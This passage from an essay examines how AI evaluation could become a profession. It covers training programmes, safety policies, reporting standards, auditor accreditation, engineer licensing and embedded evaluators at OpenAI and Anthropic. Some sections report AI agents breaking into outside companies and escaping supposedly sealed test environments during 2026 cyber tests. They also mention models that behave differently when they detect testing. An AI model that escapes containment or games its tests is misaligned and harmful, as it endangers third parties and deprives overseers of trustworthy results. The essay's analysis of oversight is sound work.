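The Valencia programme, however, was designed to mix traditions. It covered psychometrics (the science of psychological tests), statistics and human–computer interaction as well as AI, and some of its teachers came from Beijing. Hernández-Orallo, a founder of the programme, also co-wrote *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), which maps the different schools of evaluation and encourages researchers in each to learn from the others. That interest makes him less likely than most founders to teach a single method as the only one.

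The people who pass through these programmes also do not all think alike. The critic quoted above complained that by the end of a MATS cohort half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS's leadership called this incorrect but agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy. If fellows do have different concerns, they will at least not all look for the same danger.

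Some uniformity would help, because outsiders can hardly compare models when most benchmarks appear in only one company's announcements. Common rules for reporting sample sizes, failed runs and conflicts of interest would also make mistakes easier to find. Common beliefs about which dangers matter are riskier, because the whole profession could then fail to test for the same problem. Programmes could guard against this by teaching the same reporting methods while having students criticise one another's choice of what to measure, and having more than one funder would also help.

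### Courses that go out of date

AI changes much faster than surgery or reactors do. In May 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help was doubling about every 4.7 months, and that the pace was increasing. At that rate, task length would grow by about 80 per cent during a four-month course and about 34-fold during a two-year master's degree. Cybersecurity may be moving faster than other fields, but a curriculum built around the tasks that defeat today's models would be out of date before its students graduated. Halsted's residents waited up to a decade for a department of their own, and an evaluator who waits that long may find that little of the original training still applies.

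AI may also take over part of the job. Another preprint in the May newsletter describes a test in which leading coding models wrote evaluations of AI agents. Only 30 per cent of these ran successfully, and many were padded with irrelevant measurements. The researchers then built a system with templates and expert advice to correct these faults. The result describes models from early 2026 or before, so it will probably soon be out of date. The newsletter also reports evidence that research papers increasingly lag behind the best models of their day.

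Automation could also extend to the evaluator's judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human experts on "research taste", roughly, knowing which experiments are worth running. In one part of the study, the systems try to predict how experiments will turn out. If AI can match experts at this, it could suggest what to test as well as write the code for it.

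Skills in measurement and experimental design should last longer. An estimate from 50 tasks will be just as uncertain in ten years, and people will still confuse what a test measures with what its name suggests. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes growing interest in checking the competence and bias of the judges, whether human or machine. This checking matters more as AI does more of the evaluation, particularly if the judge comes from the company whose model it is grading. A course would therefore date more slowly if it spent most of its time on these skills and rewrote its practical exercises for each cohort. Graduates would also need to requalify. Rickover made officers qualify again on each new ship, and the same rule would make sense for people who test a new model every few months.

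### Teaching people who already hold senior posts

Training people who already have authority avoids the wait for students to gain it. Manne's two- or three-week course did this with federal judges. The equivalent students for AI evaluation would be the executives who approve releases, the officials who write testing rules and the board members who read safety reports. The Valencia programme was partly aimed at this group, since it sought both graduate students and people who might hold decision-making posts, but few senior executives can spare 20 hours a week for four months.

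Governments have begun to try similar programmes. Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice* describes a nine-month fellowship for 20 serving civil servants that covered how to judge whether an AI tool works. The fellowship focused on using AI in public services, a much easier problem than deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. But its fellows did not have to look for jobs afterwards and could take what they learned straight back to their departments.

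A short course cannot turn an executive into an evaluator. Judges who took Manne's course went on to use more economic concepts but no more statistics, and executives might likewise learn to talk about elicitation and containment without being able to recognise a weak test. The course could therefore centre on an exercise in which each participant receives a real evaluation report with a known flaw, such as a grader that accepted empty files, and decides whether to release the model before learning of the flaw. Participants who approve a dangerous model in the exercise may ask better questions about the next report they read.

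The source of funding would also matter, because a developer that paid for officials' training would have an interest in what they learned about testing its models. Companies with cases before the federal courts had a similar interest in Manne's course, which they helped fund. Government institutes could teach such a course themselves if they could spare enough experienced evaluators, but the Valencia programme was meant to address a shortage of them. Topgun's small staff taught both young aviators and their future commanders, but the Navy could order experienced crews to become instructors there.

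## How evaluation and safety norms reach AI developers

An evaluator can show that a model is dangerous or that a test is badly made, but the company that built the model decides what to do about it. AI developers have adopted several ideas that began with small groups of evaluators. Most leading developers publish safety policies, and some let outsiders test their models before release. Developers have been much slower to accept anything that would let an evaluator delay a product or publish a finding without the developer's consent.

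### From METR's proposal to state law

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI developers publish "responsible scaling policies". A company would name the abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and say how it would test for them. It would also list the safeguards it needed before going further, and promise to pause if it did not have them. This suited companies that took the risks seriously but did not want to stop work because of a guess, since they did not have to change anything until a test found one of these abilities.

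Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months, each with its own terms. Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels, for example, while Google DeepMind watches for Critical Capability Levels. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, so the practice had spread much further in eight months than the Hopkins entry standard had in 16 years.

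METR had a small staff and no power over anyone, so its proposal is a good example of a norm that spread without enforcement. The proposal may not have been essential, because the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and they would probably have published something anyway. METR contributed the structure, in which a test result triggers a safeguard.

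The law then made part of this compulsory. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. But companies still choose most of what their frameworks contain. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that existing rules contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have some kind of safety and security policy.

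In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's promise was valuable mainly because it would apply even when pausing put the company at a disadvantage. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival and lose influence over what happens next, but this was just as true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. California's law would not have prevented the change, since it lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Publishing a policy has become a legal requirement, but Anthropic, the first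 company to adopt METR's idea, has given up the most demanding part of it.

### The Evals-Consensus guidance

Safety policies are only as good as the tests they depend on. In June 2026 the Evals-Consensus group published its first guidance on how to run and report these tests. David Manheim, the group's head of methodology, discusses common failures in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, such as unclear reports, models trained to do well on a particular test, and models that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

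The group used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. Suppose that 24 of 40 experts agree in the first round that every report should state how many attempts failed. Some of the others object that this figure means little unless the report defines failure. The organisers pass on the objection anonymously, add a definition and ask everyone again. If 36 now agree, the rule goes into the guidance. Anonymity stops a famous professor or a large employer from swaying the rest. For much the same reason, Rickover's senior staff wrote their assessments of candidates before comparing notes.

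The organisers still decide whom to ask and what to ask about. A systematic review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) supplied material for a Delphi exercise on evaluation standards, apparently the one discussed here. Two reviewers worked on each step, but the researchers acknowledged that the review relied on subjective judgement and may have favoured highly cited work over newer or marginal views. A Delphi panel can also reach agreement by weakening a rule until nobody objects to it.

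Evals-Consensus recommends that evaluators share common practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Maintenance is easy to neglect. A sound test becomes misleading once its questions leak into models' training data, and someone has to notice this and repair or retire the test.

Individuals and organisations from around the world signed an accompanying public statement. AI Evaluation Digest describes the signatures as showing support across sectors. They are weak evidence that practice will change, however, because signing takes little effort and signatories face no penalty for ignoring the guidance afterwards.

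The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes, followed in July. It takes third-party evaluators through the steps of an evaluation in order, starting with choosing what to test. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, had also described practices in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, when it saw little scientific consensus to draw on.

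As early as May 2023, the expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) found very high agreement on 50 safety practices for leading AI companies, so a lack of agreement is probably not the main obstacle to their adoption. On average, respondents closer to the technology supported the practices more strongly than others did.

### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked how fully developers and outside evaluators were describing their work. They proposed a short form, the audit card, on which evaluators would state who did the evaluation, what access they had, who paid them and how the result was checked. Several of the researchers were affiliated with MATS, so a training programme also helped to produce this proposed standard.

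They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, giving 2 for full information, 1 for a little and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on the limitations of the evaluation (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how a company chose and paid its evaluators. Only seven of the 20 included any information about access. Reports from the same company could also differ widely, with four from Google DeepMind scoring between 0.56 and 1.44.

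Outside evaluators' reports also had gaps. The seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and government institutes averaged about 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the developers' own, but all seven scored zero on integrity. Some evaluators may have had little to disclose, and the scores measure only what a report included, not how good the tests were. Contracts may explain some of the gaps, since Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to private information on terms that the public rarely sees.

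All of these reports predate the Evals-Consensus guidance, so they provide a baseline. If 20 new reports scored the same way in 2027 contained full accounts of access and payment, that would be much better evidence of adoption than a list of signatories.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic's models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from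 going rogue*.

These failures involved basic evaluation practice. Anyone testing a dangerous ability must ensure that the test cannot harm people outside it. Two of the richest and most experienced developers both failed to do this, within a few months of each other. They are competitors and do not share an evaluation department, so the problem was evidently not limited to one careless team.

Developers could make the same mistake independently, because they are all testing more capable agents with methods designed for weaker ones. They could also pick it up from evaluators who change employers and bring their habits with them, or from a contractor that sells tests or test environments to several developers. If a contractor accidentally leaves a route to the internet open, it may do so for every client, so a trusted supplier can spread a fault much faster than a trusted teacher can. Each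 client may also assume that the others have already checked the contractor's work.

The same connections can also spread fixes. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, documented the attack on Hugging Face, and METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents. An investigator with access to both companies can recognise a fault they share. But METR works by invitation. After the corrosion at Davis-Besse, INPO could tell every American nuclear plant to look for similar damage, whereas no outside evaluator can require AI developers to check their own systems for a fault found elsewhere.

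Even a well-contained test may be a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who studies evaluation, added that results get less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Developers can therefore sometimes have scientific as well as commercial reasons to doubt a recommendation.

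### Accrediting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want developers to face something closer to a financial audit. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders, given deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously check a developer's claims about safety and security and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models used only internally. Testing only released products could miss an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

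One proposal for auditing AI companies describes four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. At this level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they need more private information and rely less on the company's statements. The proposal calls for the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly because it is hard to prove that a company has not left something out. For example, someone could switch off a safety feature in seconds and leave little trace.

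The basic tier of accreditation would certify that an auditor understands AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could qualify through their accredited staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, so the scheme would not shut out newcomers while the profession is short of people. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers as part-time auditors, since many already have the technical skills.

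A separate body would oversee AI auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The body would set standards, repeat some audits to check them, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than a government agency can.

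Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or set standards for it, so they could benefit from a requirement to hire auditors. That is no reason to dismiss the proposal, and not every author endorses all of it. To guard against capture, the paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry, and that people from outside both industries have significant representation on the oversight body's board. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

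### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues that the main problem is the people who build AI, because some do not know how to build better systems and others have employers who tell them not to. She proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence, as doctors do. Engineers would have to complete standardised training, show competence and follow binding technical and ethical rules. Those who fell below the minimum standard could face malpractice claims or lose their licences.

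A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would run the system. It would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma is sure that training a model does, but would let the board decide whether testing one does, so it is unclear whether the people who ran the faulty tests of 2026 would have needed a licence. She would exempt academic research and open-source work because licences traditionally apply to people who sell a service to the public. A frontier developer might try to describe much of its own work as research to qualify for the exemption.

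Another law professor, Bryan Choi, doubts that AI engineers should be held to a professional standard of care, because the field is new and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that this is why it needs to become a profession, since a licensing board would force engineers to work out what competent practice is. The history of medicine partly supports her, but American reformers had a working example at Hopkins before the states tightened their licensing rules. AI has no equally clear example of a developer whose methods everyone should copy.

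She accepts that the process could take years. Her model for a good standard is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years preparing it, about twice as long as frontier safety policies have existed.

She also acknowledges that some professions use licences mainly to keep competitors out. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Entry rules for AI engineers could likewise protect incumbents and exclude capable people who could not afford the required degree, as stricter medical schools did. Members of the public on the board might reduce this risk but would not remove it, because they would depend on engineers to explain which requirements mattered.

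| | Accredited auditors | Licensed engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Audit fees, staff time at developers and an oversight body | Training, examinations, insurance and a federal board |
| Speed | Basic audits can start now, but the two highest levels need more research | Probably years |
| Coverage | Whole companies, including unreleased models, but only at the frontier | Commercial AI of every kind, but not academic or open-source work |
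| Main risk of capture | Auditors go easy on the companies that pay them | Licence holders keep out competitors |

For frontier developers, accreditation looks like the better place to start. There are far fewer evaluators to assess than engineers, and evaluation work already exists in a basic form. A mistake in the first version would also do less damage, because it would not stop thousands of people from working.

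Unlike accreditation, licensing would protect people inside the company. An engineer could refuse an order by citing a rule that also bound every competitor's engineers, and the company could not easily find a replacement willing to break it. Accredited auditors could not offer that protection to employees who bring them problems.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. A year later they ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic said it wanted the exercise to help establish best practices, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both arrangements were voluntary, and the companies could have ended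 them.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model's training and question the staff, and might catch problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Bank regulators and American nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way.

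More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026. They asked for evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own senior risk staff, control over what they publish, and protection from retaliation. They also said an evaluating organisation should have no other significant business with the company it examines. The Forum has its own standard, AEF-1, which it says METR and two other organisations have begun to use.

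Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet the last of these conditions. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic was to pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, and it said that standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled.

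The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it only redacted confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports.

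Developers have secrets worth protecting, and an evaluator who worked at one company this month and its rival the next could accidentally give away a great deal. But the same information may reveal both how a model works and why it is dangerous. If the company alone decides what to keep secret, it can remove the evidence for an embarrassing finding and truthfully say that it only protected a secret.

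In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators who work inside a company learn much less if its employees will not talk to them.

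On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than the broad survey it had proposed.
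- Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests, but may not tell the public about results from models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

The agreements bring real gains. Apollo can say where OpenAI has removed something and how that affects its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding only because it is unfavourable. But thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge, and the terms support this view. The four evaluators see selected material for a few weeks or months, have no access to OpenAI's internal messages, and are not responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The three dismissed employees also saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

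Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff both signed the September letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, their organisations accepted less than the signatories had requested. They may have been right, since refusing would probably have left them with nothing to examine. Their position shows how little evaluators can demand when a company is free to choose another evaluator or none. More access would not solve every problem either, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates.

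### What could strengthen their position

Companies want favourable reports from evaluators such as METR because customers and investors value them more than reports from the developer itself. This gives well-known evaluators some bargaining power, but only while they can turn work down. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem was money and that nobody had settled who would pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest several other sources of pressure. Insurers could refuse to cover unaudited AI risks, and governments could buy AI for health or defence only from audited companies.

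The White House accord of 29 September adds little. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it, and it includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but its steps are voluntary and it has no legal force. It may even have weakened the promises made earlier that month, because a vague industry-wide promise is easier for a company to meet than its own. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

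Illinois will require audits from 2028. This should help evaluators more than any pledge, because a developer that dislikes one auditor's terms will have to find another instead of going without. How much it helps will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see. The delay also matters, because developers and evaluators will have settled many of their habits by then, under terms that the developers largely wrote. Models will also be more capable if the length of cyber tasks they can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in May 2026. At that rate, the tasks will be about 19 times as long by January 2028 (2 to the power of 20/4.7).

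A register of auditors, such as California's, shows buyers who offers audits, but it is a guide to quality only if somebody tests the auditors listed and can remove them. The American Medical Association's lists of medical schools became powerful only after state licensing boards began to refuse diplomas from the worst schools.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer cannot avoid these powers by choosing a more lenient evaluator, although it could delay releasing a model in Europe.

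The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to use qualified outside evaluators for models with the most serious risks. A company is exempt if it starts looking early and still cannot find any. While trained evaluators remain scarce, a developer may be able to avoid an outside evaluation without breaking the code.
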